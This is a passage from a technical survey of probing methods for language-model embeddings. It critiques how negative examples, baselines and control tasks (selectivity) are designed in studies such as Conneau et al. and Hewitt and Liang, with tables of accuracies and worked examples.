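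Ganesh J and colleagues found no correlation between tweet length and performance on word content for any model, which counts against this explanation. If short texts were the reason, scores should fall as tweets get longer, just as Adi and colleagues' scores fell roughly steadily with length.

Word frequency probably accounts for much of the success, but the Zipf calculation can't explain all of it. Its best F1 is about 84%, and even a million-word vocabulary would raise the best sentence-blind accuracy only to 87%. Either the tweet embeddings contribute something or the word vectors contain cues other than frequency. The vocabulary might, for example, include foreign words and odd strings that rarely appear in this dataset's tweets. Such cues are the more likely explanation if the probe had no hidden layer, because it then couldn't match words to tweets. Training the same probe without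 the tweet embedding would show which explanation is right, but Ganesh J and colleagues report no such baseline.

Their hashtag task has better-matched negatives in one respect. Given a tweet and one of its words, the probe predicts whether the word is a hashtag, and the negatives are other words from the same tweet. The probe therefore can't rely on the tweet's topic or length. It can still rely on the word itself, either because the word's vector belongs to a string that starts with "#" or because people use that word mostly as a hashtag. Eleven of the thirteen models score 99.3%, although they differ enormously on most other tasks. Paragraph2Vec scores 85.6% and FastText 89.1%. One would expect such uniform scores if the word alone were enough, but here too there is no baseline to confirm it.

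Two more of the suite's tasks have the same weakness. In the named entity task, the negatives are random phrases from the same tweet that aren't names. Averaged GloVe vectors score highest, at 98.1%, perhaps because "London" is a name in almost any tweet. In the slang task, the probe receives a nonstandard word such as "tmrw" and a candidate for its standard form, which is chosen at random in the negatives. Scores are lower, from 62.3% to 80.5%, but the tweet is nearly irrelevant because "tomorrow" is the standard form of "tmrw" whatever else the tweet contains. A low score is therefore hardly evidence of a defect in the tweet's embedding.

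### Reversed pairs

In Adi and colleagues' word-order task, the probe has to predict which of two words came first. Each negative example is a positive one with the two words swapped, so each word appears equally often in each position and with each label, which leaves no frequency cue.

Averaged word vectors nevertheless reached 70%, although an average is the same for every order of the words. The cue is in the pair. In English, "the" tends to come before the noun it accompanies, and "however" tends to come early in a sentence. Suppose that in a share $\pi_{ab}$ of the sentences containing both $a$ and $b$, $a$ comes first. A sentence-blind classifier can always guess the usual order, and its accuracy is the average over pairs of

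$$\max(\pi_{ab},\, 1-\pi_{ab})$$

Swapping the words balances the individual words but leaves this preference intact.

Adi and colleagues measured the effect by training and testing the probe on the word pairs alone. For averaged vectors, removing the sentence embedding lowered accuracy by only about three points, to roughly 67%, so most of the probe's accuracy came from general facts about English. They suggest that the last three points reflect links between word order and the presence of other words. For example, a sentence containing both "was" and "by" may be passive, which makes it more likely that the person affected comes before the verb.

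The LSTM auto-encoder's embeddings, by contrast, clearly encode word order. With 1,000 dimensions, accuracy reached 91%, and it fell substantially when the probe no longer received the embedding. If one compared both encoders only with the 50% baseline, the averages would seem to encode about half as much order as the LSTM, when they actually encode almost none.

Adi and colleagues also repeated the word-order task on shuffled sentences, using the same encoders but training new probes. In a shuffled sentence, either word of a pair is equally likely to come first, so the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the two words, not the sentence, falls to 50%. Accuracy fell to chance with averaged word vectors, dropped only a little with the LSTM auto-encoder, and went from 81.1% to 76.5% with skip-thought.

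Skip-thought's score on shuffled sentences is lower but arguably more impressive. It is 26.5 points above what the word pairs provide, compared with about 14 points on natural sentences, if the 67% for the other word vectors is a fair guide. The small drops are also hard to interpret, because the encoders may depend partly on normal word order, or the task may be harder once the usual order of a pair no longer helps, as Adi and colleagues point out.

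The tweet suite includes the same task with the same kind of negatives, and averaged GloVe vectors score highest of the thirteen models on it, at 61.3%. Ganesh J and colleagues call this their most surprising result. They suggest the same explanation as Adi and colleagues, that word order correlates with particular words.

The probe may be the reason that all the models scored about the same. As with word content, a linear probe can't use the sentence embedding to choose between the answers. Whatever the embedding, swapping the two words changes the score by

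$$(v_1 - v_2)\cdot(w_1 - w_2)$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the probe's weights for the first and second word vector. If Ganesh J and colleagues' probe had no hidden layer, even a perfect record of the tweet's word order would have been almost useless to it. The scores would then mostly measure how predictable the order of two words is on Twitter.

### Altered sentences

When the input is a single sentence embedding, there is no second input to replace or swap with the first, so negative examples must be different sentences. Conneau and colleagues altered sentences in three ways for the remaining tasks in their suite.

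**Bigram shift** swaps two adjacent words at random, as in "What you are doing out there?"

**Semantic odd man out** replaces a random noun or verb with another, as in "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where the original had "ploy". A randomly chosen word would often form a very unlikely pair with its neighbor, so Conneau and colleagues chose replacements whose pairs with the preceding and following words are about as frequent in the corpus as the original pairs.

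**Coordination inversion** swaps the two coordinate clauses of a sentence. For example, it would turn "It was late, but nobody wanted to leave" into "Nobody wanted to leave, but it was late". The sentences are balanced for the lengths of the two clauses.

For the last two tasks, Conneau and colleagues also ensured that no sentence appears in both its original and its altered form. The table shows accuracies in percent, and guessing gives 50%. The first two rows show simple classifiers that work from the text. The LSTMs are the translation and parse-tree encoders whose scores on the other seven tasks appeared earlier.

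| | Bigram shift | Odd man out | Coordination inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of words | 49.5 | 38.0 | 50.5 |
| Counts of words and adjacent pairs | 63.8 | 39.9 | 55.7 |
| Averaged word vectors | 50.8 | 54.2 | 54.8 |
| LSTM, translation | 73.7 | 73.2 | 75.4 |
| LSTM, parse trees | 82.1 | 73.2 | 71.9 |
| People | 98.0 | 81.2 | 85.0 |

Bigram shift is the easiest to detect without any grasp of grammar. Swapping two adjacent words in the middle of a sentence creates three new word pairs, some of which will be very rare in normal English. A classifier that counts adjacent pairs gets 63.8% after seeing only 100,000 sentences, and one trained on far more text would presumably do better. The translation encoder's 73.7% is about ten points above this crude measure of local word order, so it is weak evidence that the embedding encodes sentence structure.

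On odd man out, the classifiers that count words do worse than guessing. Conneau and colleagues take this as confirmation that pairs of adjacent words don't reveal the out-of-place word. But on a balanced task with two labels, reversing every answer of a classifier that scores 38% would give 62%. The word counts therefore do carry a cue, but it is associated with opposite labels in the training and test data.

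The cause is probably that Conneau and colleagues, as a precaution, never use the same replacement word in both the training and the test set. Words used as replacements in training therefore appear in the test set only as original words. They are slightly more common in the intact test sentences, because each altered sentence has lost one of its original words. Words used as replacements in the test set appear in training only as original words, so they are more common in intact sentences during training but in altered ones during testing. A classifier that learned from individual words would be wrong in both cases.

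This reversed cue can't have inflated the encoders' scores, since a probe that relied on it would lose accuracy. But it makes the comparison with word counts less informative, because the design pushes that baseline's accuracy below 50%, which makes it easy to beat. Another puzzling result is that even an LSTM with random weights scored 73.3% on this task.

The averaged vectors score 54.8% on coordination inversion. Exchanging two clauses leaves the words the same, so an average should score 50%, and with 10,000 test sentences, chance variation is only about one point either way. Something about how the sentences were chosen or processed must therefore differ slightly between the intact and the inverted ones. The effect is small compared with the translation encoder's 75.4%, but it would have gone unnoticed without a baseline that can't detect the order of clauses.

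All three tasks are still in use. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* applies them to the layers of large language models, so their flaws affect current research.

### Altered sentences that are still fine

An alteration doesn't always make a sentence worse. Swapping two words turns "he slowly nodded" into "he nodded slowly", and many pairs of clauses work in either order. In one odd-man-out sentence, Conneau and colleagues have someone pull out a "large round onion" instead of the original cork, but they concede that this is arguably no stranger than the original. A sentence that is labeled anomalous but isn't is a false negative example.

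To estimate how common these are, Conneau and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge 1,000 random test sentences from each task. They collected at least ten judgments per sentence but kept only those from workers who had rated at least ten control sentences with at least 90% accuracy. The control sentences were ones that two of the paper's authors had judged the same way in a blind test. This filter left an average of 12 judgments per sentence for bigram shift, but only 2.9 for coordination inversion and 2.5 for odd man out, so the majority vote on an odd-man-out sentence often comes from two or three people.

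The human judges in the table disagreed with the labels on 2% of the bigram-shift sentences, 15% of the inversions and 18.8% of the odd-man-out sentences. For odd man out, they judged 62% of the sentences intact, when only 48% were. If the 18.8% disagreement rate describes the same sentences, the judges accepted about 32% of the altered sentences, which serve as the negatives, and rejected only 5% of the originals.

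A probe can exceed these human scores. The label records whether a program altered the sentence, and a probe can detect traces of the program that readers would miss, much as some probes learned the parser's mistakes. A probe that scored 90% on odd man out would probably have found such a trace.

Another approach is to remove false negative examples before the experiment. In *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension* (2019), Kim, Patel and colleagues built four tasks by changing question words, articles, conjunctions or the boundary between two sentences. Three annotators rated each example as natural, unnatural or neither. An altered example stayed in the dataset only if most annotators called it unnatural, and an original only if most called it natural.

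Some of the alterations needed this filter. Kim and colleagues misplaced sentence boundaries by moving them a random number of words, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two and rounded. About a fifth of such draws round to zero and leave the boundary where it was. They also found that replacing a single "the" with "a" usually left a sentence acceptable, although it often changed the meaning. They therefore used only sentences with several "the"s or several "a"s and replaced them all.

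Filtering left only 456 to 584 examples in each of the four datasets, with about 400 for training a probe. It also favours blatant alterations, since a majority of annotators is less likely to label subtle ones correctly. Individual annotators scored 82% to 88% on the final data, but these scores are not an independent check. The filter kept only examples that the majority labelled correctly, so with three annotators an individual's accuracy depends only on how often all three agreed.

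### Wrong verb forms in four languages

In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) made negatives by breaking subject-verb agreement, as in "They works together". They listed frequent verbs with their present-tense forms in English, Turkish, Russian and Georgian, found Wikipedia sentences containing one of those forms, and changed the verb to a different form in half of them. The method needs no parser, so it is practical for languages without a good one.

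However, random replacement can introduce a frequency cue. Suppose a verb has two present-tense forms, and 80% of its uses have the first. The first form will then appear in 80% of the intact sentences and 20% of the altered ones. A classifier that uses the verb form and ignores the subject can therefore be 80% accurate. Eger and colleagues don't mention balancing the forms. Sampling the original sentences so that each form of a verb is equally common could remove this cue.

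The same alteration can also have different effects in different languages. Turkish usually omits subject pronouns, so changing "I am coming" to the form for "you are coming" often produces another grammatical sentence. This happens far less often in English. Across seven encoders, Eger and colleagues found a negative correlation between English and Turkish scores on this task. Grammatical sentences labelled as negatives may have contributed to that, although seven encoders are too few to support a firm conclusion. Bigram shift has a similar problem in languages with freer word order. Eger and colleagues note that an earlier adaptation of the suite to Polish dropped the task because word order may play only a minor role in that language.

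### Choosing and auditing negatives

Each of these problems is fairly easy to find with the right check, and most checks take little effort. A reasonable procedure follows.

1. State what a negative should share with its positive, such as topic, length and word frequency, and generate it by changing only what the property requires.
2. Balance the parts. Every word, verb form or partner should occur about equally often in positives and negatives.
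3. Train a sentence-blind classifier if the task has other inputs. If the embedding is the only input, train classifiers on word counts and adjacent pairs. Report their scores next to the probe's.
4. Investigate any baseline that scores well below chance, since it means that a cue has changed direction between training and test.
5. Ask several people to judge a random sample of the negatives without showing them the labels. With 200 negatives, of which 15% turn out to be acceptable, the estimate is uncertain by about five points either way.
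6. Test the probe on negatives made by a different method from those in its training data. A probe that has learned the property should still do fairly well, while one that has learned the traces of a particular program should not.

Another check is to alter some sentences without making them wrong. If a probe rejects these too, it has learned to detect alterations. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) makes this kind of comparison without a classifier. It alters each sentence once with surface noise and once with a change of meaning, such as a negation, and measures how far each change moves the embedding. If noise moves it about as far as negation does, a probe's success on altered sentences is weak evidence that the embeddings capture meaning.

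The number of negatives matters as well as their quality. Eger and colleagues repeated four binary tasks with label ratios of 1:5 and 1:10. For bigram shift and verb agreement, the encoders' scores still correlated well with those from balanced data, typically between 0.6 and 0.8. For subject number and passive detection, the correlation was typically zero, though they counted any correlation with a p-value above 0.2 as zero. With seven encoders, that threshold hides moderate correlations, but the comparison of encoders clearly can depend on the ratio.

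The hardest decision is how similar to make the negatives to the positives. Easy negatives let a classifier rely on shortcuts, while very hard ones are more likely to be positives mislabeled as negatives. Li and colleagues measured both effects when they tested whether a language-inference model could tell if a proposition belongs to a given sentence. The model reads both texts, so this was not a probe of an embedding. Half of the negatives came from unrelated documents and half from other sentences in the same document. The model wrongly accepted 10.5% of the negatives from unrelated documents and 16.0% of those from the same document.

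About 5% of the negatives were definitions such as "Timothée Chalamet is an actor", and the model accepted 43% of these, compared with 11.7% of the rest. Li and colleagues found that these definitions were true in context, so accepting them wasn't really a mistake. For instance, the target sentence might be "He began his acting career in short films", where "he" is Chalamet. Before generating the data, the researcher has to decide whether "belongs to the sentence" includes what the surrounding text makes clear, because that determines whether such a pair is a negative.

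A little algebra shows what false negative examples do to a score. Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the negatives actually have the property and otherwise resemble the positives. In a balanced test set, a probe that judges every example correctly will disagree with the label on those cases, so its measured accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

People accepted altered odd-man-out sentences at a rate of $\varepsilon = 0.32$, at which a perfect judge of acceptability would score only 84%. Training suffers less, because the share of training examples with the property that are labelled positive is $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, more than half for any $\varepsilon$ below 1. With enough data, the probe should still learn to classify them as positive. Money that covers checking only some of the examples by hand is therefore better spent on the test set.

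Harder negatives also have mixed effects when used to train encoders. In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2020), sentence encoders trained with hard negatives matched or beat the standard method on five of six classification tasks, but matched or beat both comparison methods on only three. A probing task can use negatives of more than one difficulty. Li and colleagues reported error rates for easy and hard negatives separately, so a reader can see how much of a good score depends on the easy ones.

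## Probe capacity and control tasks

Carefully chosen negative examples keep cues out of the data, but a probe can still learn much of a task by itself. If different sentences have different embeddings, a strong enough probe with enough data can recover any property of the sentences, regardless of what the encoder learned in training. A real probe's ability to do this depends on its training data and its capacity, which is the number of different labellings it can learn, whatever the embeddings represent.

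Bisazza and Tump (2018), in *The Lazy Encoder*, found that probes can predict a feature that the encoder doesn't represent. After training encoders to translate from French, they gave a made-up binary feature to a random half of the vocabulary and trained probes to predict it from the encoder's fixed word vectors. A linear probe was right 86% of the time and a non-linear one 98%. The probes could memorise which words had the feature because each word always has the same vector and the same words occurred in the training and test data.

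Bisazza and Tump solved the problem by splitting the vocabulary of 30,000 words in half, then training the probe on one half and testing it on the other. They averaged the results over five random splits. With these splits, probes could not predict a word's tense, number or gender from its fixed vector any better than by guessing the most common class, but they could from the vectors that the encoder computes for words in context.

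### The case for simple and for complex probes

One response is to keep the probe simple. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) argues that a linear probe measures something well defined, namely how well weighted sums of a layer's features separate the classes. Training one is also a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. Ettinger and colleagues add that if only a complex classifier can extract a property, the classifier may be reconstructing it from other information in the embedding. Their own "simpler" classifier needed a hidden layer, though, because a linear probe can't match a word to a sentence.

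The argument for complex probes is that an encoder may represent a property non-linearly, and a linear probe would then miss it. Conneau and colleagues used a hidden layer of 50 to 200 units for this reason, and also published results for linear probes. The table compares the two kinds of probe on their LSTM translation encoder and on averaged word vectors.

| | Translation, linear | Translation, hidden layer | Gain | Average, linear | Average, hidden layer | Gain |
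|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree depth | 45.7 | 51.7 | 6.0 | 32.3 | 37.1 | 4.8 |
| Coordination inversion | 71.8 | 75.4 | 3.6 | 52.7 | 54.8 | 2.1 |
| Odd man out | 69.9 | 73.2 | 3.3 | 50.3 | 54.2 | 3.9 |
| Subject number | 88.1 | 90.3 | 2.2 | 81.9 | 82.1 | 0.2 |
| Length | 79.3 | 80.1 | 0.8 | 54.8 | 66.6 | 11.8 |

Conneau and colleagues conclude that a linear probe can extract most of the properties. They note that the translation encoder gains more than three points from a nonlinear probe only on tree depth, odd man out and coordination inversion, which arguably require the most nuanced linguistic knowledge.

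The results for averaged word embeddings cast doubt on whether these gains reveal a non-linear code for sentence structure. An average has no information about word order, yet the hidden layer raises its tree-depth score by 4.8 points, nearly as much as it raises the translation encoder's. The hidden layer presumably makes better use of cues from individual words, and may do the same with the translation encoder's embeddings. The large gain on length is better evidence of non-linear encoding, because an average's norm carries some information about length and a linear probe can't compute a norm.

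For ranking encoders, the choice between a linear and a non-linear probe often matters little. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that non-linear probes raised accuracy but left the conclusions unchanged. In *On the data requirements of probing* (2022), 65,600 training examples were not enough to establish a difference on bigram shift between a linear probe and one with 20 hidden units, both trained on BERT's embeddings. The linear probe had 769 parameters and the other had 15,401. (The paper gives 799 for the linear probe, but 768 weights and a bias make 769.)

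Eger and colleagues found less stability when they scored seven encoders on nine English tasks with several classifiers and training-set sizes. Scores from logistic regression and from a probe with a hidden layer had an average correlation of 0.79, but the correlation was only 0.48 for the pair of training-set sizes that agreed least. Scores from logistic regression and naive Bayes, both simple classifiers, had an average correlation of only 0.20, so two simple probes can disagree more than a simple and a complex one.

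Agreement between probes also doesn't show that either score reflects the encoder, since both probes could be memorising. Testing for memorisation requires a task that a probe can solve only by memorising.

### Constructing a control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed such a task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed word representations, not sentence embeddings, from ELMo, a language model whose two LSTM layers each produce a context-dependent vector for each word. Their main probing task was part-of-speech tagging with the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a corpus of parsed English sentences. Building a control task for it takes five steps.

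1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. For each type $v$, draw a random label $C(v)$ from the labels of the real task. Hewitt and Liang drew each tag with the probability it has in the corpus, so that common tags stay common.
3. Label every token by its type. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th word of a sentence, its label is $C(x_i)$, regardless of context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with these labels, and test it on held-out sentences.
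5. Subtract the control accuracy from the real accuracy. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Because the labels are drawn at random, the encoder can't have learned them during its own training. If they followed some rule of English, the encoder might represent that rule, and a high control score would no longer be evidence that the probe had memorised the labels. The labels also need structure, so every occurrence of a word gets the same label. If each token had its own random label, nothing the probe learned in training would help with new sentences, and every probe would score at chance, whatever its capacity.

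A probe can memorise labels only for words it has seen. If a share $s$ of the test tokens belong to types that occur in the training data, and guessing is right with probability $c$ on the rest, the highest control accuracy one can expect is

$$s + (1-s)\,c$$

As an example, take three tags (determiner, noun and verb) and two training sentences, "the dogs walk" and "a walk ended". The test sentence is "the cat ended a walk". Suppose the random draw gives these labels:

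| | the | cat | ended | a | walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | noun |
| Control label | verb | determiner | noun | determiner | verb |

"Walk" is a verb in the first training sentence and a noun in the second, but its control label is "verb" in both. A probe that can identify words and memorise a label for each will label "the", "ended", "a" and "walk" correctly. "Cat" is not in the training data, so the probe can only guess its label, with a one in three chance of being right if all labels are equally likely. The highest expected accuracy on the control task is therefore $4/5 + 1/5 \times 1/3$, or about 87%.

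Suppose instead that the vectors encode only a word's part of speech. A probe could get all five real tags right, including the one for "cat". On the control task, it would have to give "the" and "a" the same label, and "cat" and "walk" the same label, so it would get at least one word in each pair wrong. It could therefore get at most three of the five control labels right, and its selectivity would be at least 40 points. A probe that memorises every word gets at least four of the five control labels right, so its selectivity would be at most 20 points, or at most zero if it also guesses "cat" correctly. With thousands of word types, such lucky guesses average out.

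If the training and test data share no words, the ceiling on control task accuracy is chance. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, argues that control tasks don't apply to its probes because it keeps all test words out of the training data. This is a fair argument against running the control, but the split only stops a probe from relying on memorised words. A probe might still use word length as a cue, for example, since longer words tend to contain more of any given letter.

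### Tagging and dependency edges

In the second real task, the probe has to find each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically. In "the dog barked", the head of "the" is "dog" and the head of "dog" is "barked". The answer is a position in the sentence, so the number of possible answers varies with the sentence's length. For the control version, Hewitt and Liang therefore randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last.

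This task uses a bilinear probe instead of a linear one, because a linear probe takes one vector at a time and can't relate two words. The bilinear probe scores word $j$ as the head of word $i$ by $h_j^\top A h_i$, a weighted sum of products of the two vectors' coordinates. The other probes are MLPs with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives accuracy in percent for probes trained without regularisation.

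| Probe | Tagging | Control | Selectivity | Edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The discussion of these results in the paper gives 16.7 for the bilinear probe and 1.3 for the one with two hidden layers, but those figures belong to probes trained with dropout.)

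Adding one hidden layer to a linear probe for tagging raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. The two probes look interchangeable on the real task alone, although the one with the hidden layer can learn an arbitrary tag for nearly every word. The linear probe can also memorise a great deal, since its control accuracy of 71.2% is far above what guessing would achieve with 45 tags.

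On dependency edges, the probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the control task's random rules than on real grammar, because it had to memorise only one of three rules per word, while the real task requires finding the right word among all those in the sentence. For the same reason, a selectivity of 6.6 on edges isn't comparable to one of 26.0 on tagging. The hidden layer raised accuracy on real edges by 3.3 points, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some information about syntax. For such a task they would consider an MLP, provided that it is also tuned for selectivity.

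Hewitt and Liang also compared the tagging mistakes of ten linear probes and ten probes with a hidden layer (MLPs). The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment", where "rental" counts as an adjective. But they often labelled singular proper nouns as plural if the word ended in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." Hewitt and Liang suggest that the MLP detects signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and then combines them. If so, the distinction comes from the probe, and its mistakes are weak evidence of how ELMo represents proper nouns.

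### Making a probe more selective

Researchers had mostly used dropout, which sets a random subset of activations to zero during training, to limit the capacity of their probes. Hewitt and Liang compared it with smaller hidden layers, less training data, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and stopping training early. For each probe, they then picked by hand a setting that gave both high accuracy and high selectivity. The table shows the selectivities.

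| Probe | Tagging, default | Dropout | Hand-picked | Edges, default | Dropout | Hand-picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
| One hidden layer | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

Dropout made the MLPs slightly less selective in tagging and had mixed effects on edges. A likely reason is that many coordinates carry information about a word's identity, so a probe can still recognise the word when some are missing. But dropout helped the bilinear probe much more than the weight decay Hewitt and Liang chose for it, even though they wrote in their summary that the hand-picked settings beat dropout in every case.

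For tagging, the most effective change was to shrink the hidden layer from 1,000 units to ten. This lowered the real accuracy of the probe with one hidden layer by only 0.1 points, while its control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. Training on fewer sentences also made tagging probes more selective, which suggests that the real task takes fewer examples to learn than a random label for every word. On dependency edges, training on fewer sentences greatly reduced real accuracy. Weight decay worked better there, although it lowered the accuracy of the probe with one hidden layer from 92.3% to 90.5%. No method worked over a broad range of settings, so finding a selective MLP requires some search over them.

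The number of parameters turns out to be a poor guide to capacity. The hand-picked linear probe first reduces ELMo's 1,024 coordinates to ten weighted sums and then computes the 45 tag scores from those. That takes $1{,}024 \times 10 + 10 \times 45 = 10{,}690$ weights, exactly as many as the MLP with ten hidden units. The only difference is the ReLU step in between, and control accuracy is 64.0% without it and 80.6% with it. (One passage in the paper gives the MLP 45 hidden units instead of ten. It would then have 48,105 weights, about as many as the unrestricted linear probe's 46,080, which scored 71.2%.)

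### Comparing layers

Several earlier studies found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison using selectivity and added an LSTM with random weights that receives the same input word vectors as ELMo's first layer.

| | Linear, accuracy | Selectivity | One hidden layer, accuracy | Selectivity |
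|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The first layer has higher accuracy, and the second has higher selectivity. With the MLP, the untrained network is even 0.1 points more accurate than the second layer. Judged by that comparison alone, ELMo's training would appear to have contributed nothing to the representation of parts of speech.

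Word identity could explain this. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can often predict its tag. Words may be easier to identify from the first layer's vectors because that layer is closer to the input. The linear probe's control accuracy, calculated by subtracting selectivity from tagging accuracy, falls from 75.7% for the untrained network to 71.2% for the first layer and 65.2% for the second. Probes on the second layer can rely less on word identity and still tag almost as well, so their success must depend more on something that ELMo learned.

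Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, had already found evidence for the same explanation with other encoders. When they trained probes to predict a neighbouring word from a word's vector, an untrained LSTM outperformed every trained one. Its high tagging scores also depended on having many labelled examples to memorise from.

These results don't prove that the second layer represents parts of speech better. In his blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt writes that they are consistent with the word-identity explanation but only reopen the question. If a layer lost some information about word identity but represented parts of speech as well as before, its control score would fall and its selectivity would rise.

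The pattern is also weaker for dependency edges than Hewitt and Liang suggest when they call the second layer more selective with all probes. The second layer was more selective with the MLP (1.4 against −1.0), but with the bilinear probe the first layer was both more selective (6.7 against 6.2) and more accurate (89.7% against 84.5%).

### What selectivity does and does not measure

High selectivity is evidence that a probe's success takes more than memorising a label for each word, but it does not measure how much of the score comes from memorising. Although a linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on tagging and 71.2% on the control task, this does not mean that 71.2 points of its tagging score came from memorising and the other 26.0 from ELMo. A probe that can memorise labels may not need to do so for tagging.

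*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) describes a way to measure how much a probe memorises when trained on the real labels. The researchers split the training sentences at random into two halves and trained the probe on one. They then compared its accuracy on test words found only in that half with its accuracy on test words found only in the other. Because the split is random, the two groups of words are equally difficult on average, so any higher accuracy on the first group must come from having seen those words in training.

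They applied this to part-of-speech tagging with the vectors of a Czech-to-English translation encoder. With contextual vectors and the full training set, the advantage was zero for a linear probe and 1.6 points for an MLP with 512 hidden units. The MLP in the ELMo experiments could learn random tags for nearly every word, but this one apparently relied little on such memorisation when the vectors contained a real pattern. The encoders and languages differ, and the method mostly covers rarer words, because a common word almost always occurs in both halves. Still, low selectivity does not prove that a probe got a good score by memorising.

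With fixed word vectors, the advantage from having seen a word was larger, at 5.4 points for the linear probe and 4.1 for the MLP. The simpler probe gained more, so greater capacity doesn't always lead to more memorising.

Selectivity also tends to favour simple probes when the real task is easy. If a linear probe scores 97.2% on the real task, a more complex probe can gain at most 2.8 points there but far more on the control task. The more complex probe will then almost certainly have lower selectivity, even if it extracts information that the linear probe misses.

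In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 language models, most of them much newer than ELMo, in six languages. The probes predicted a word's inflection (past tense or plural, for example) and its lexeme, which for "walked" is "walk". Linear probes were on average more selective than MLPs on both tasks, which Li and Subramani take as a sign that the MLPs' extra capacity captures spurious correlations. For inflection, however, linear accuracy was mostly above 90%, so the MLPs had little room to raise their selectivity by doing better on the real task.

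Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for lexemes, on a scale where 1 is perfect accuracy. Li and Subramani conclude that high lexeme accuracy in the early layers mostly reflects surface correlations. But a word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, so a probe can do well on both the real task and the control task by memorising each form. Selectivity would therefore be low even if a model's vectors grouped "walk" and "walked" perfectly, unless many of the test words were new to the probe. Training on some forms of each lexeme and testing on others would be a better test of that grouping.

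Control accuracy depends on the embedding as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) built a part-of-speech control task for GPT-2 and ran it on the trained model and on a copy with random weights. An MLP probe's control accuracy was 69.6% on the trained model and 45.7% on the random one, while a linear probe's was 48.8% and 35.8%.

Li and colleagues also tested a method with no separate probe. They trained a sequence of vectors, placed before the text, that makes GPT-2 name the part of speech itself. This method had the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points against 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe. But on real tags with the random model, it scored 13.1%, about the same as guessing the most common tag, while the MLP reached 47.9%. The two controls therefore rank the methods differently by how much they learn on their own. This may be because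 the trained vectors can use GPT-2's own layers to memorise random labels, which works only if those layers do something useful with words.

The untrained network had higher control scores than the trained one in the ELMo experiments, but lower scores in the GPT-2 experiments. This may be because the untrained LSTM still received ELMo's trained word vectors, while the random GPT-2 had no trained parts. In both cases, the control score depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the vectors. Selectivity therefore describes a probe and an embedding together, and does not measure how much information about a property the embedding contains. It is safest to use selectivity to compare two probes on the same vectors, because comparing two sets of vectors mixes differences in how they encode the property with differences in how easily a probe can identify words.

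### Choosing what the probe could memorise

Random labels for word types are useful when a probe might memorise words, but other tasks have other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes a language model's internal states at different positions in its step-by-step reasoning to predict which lead to success. Success rates differ by position, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore built their control tasks around position.

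One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can predict the label only by detecting the position. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomizes which states are labeled successful. All 50 main probes beat this second control, by an average AUC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must distinguish successful from unsuccessful states at the same position.

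Control tasks are harder to choose for sentence embeddings, and Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend them to properties of whole sentences. Few sentences occur in both the training and the test data, so if each distinct sentence had its own random label, $s$ would be close to zero and no probe could beat chance. Labels based on a word in the sentence would give the probe something to memorise, but the control score would depend on which word the researcher chose.

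## Controls for whole sentences: shuffled labels, untrained encoders and word counts

Whole sentences almost never recur, so when a control task gives each sentence its own random label, every probe scores at about chance on the test sentences, however much it can memorise.

Hewitt and Liang assign a random label to each word type. They contrast this with earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, who gave each example its own random label to see how well neural networks could fit noise. Many probing studies nevertheless shuffle labels among individual examples, measure accuracy on test examples, subtract it from the accuracy with real labels, and call the difference selectivity.

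### Selectivity with shuffled labels

Kokot and Poelman did this for their probes of question type in seven languages. They trained three control probes per task on shuffled labels and divided the difference by the control score. With $a$ for the real accuracy and $c$ for the control accuracy, their selectivity is

$$S = \frac{a-c}{c} = \frac{a}{c} - 1$$

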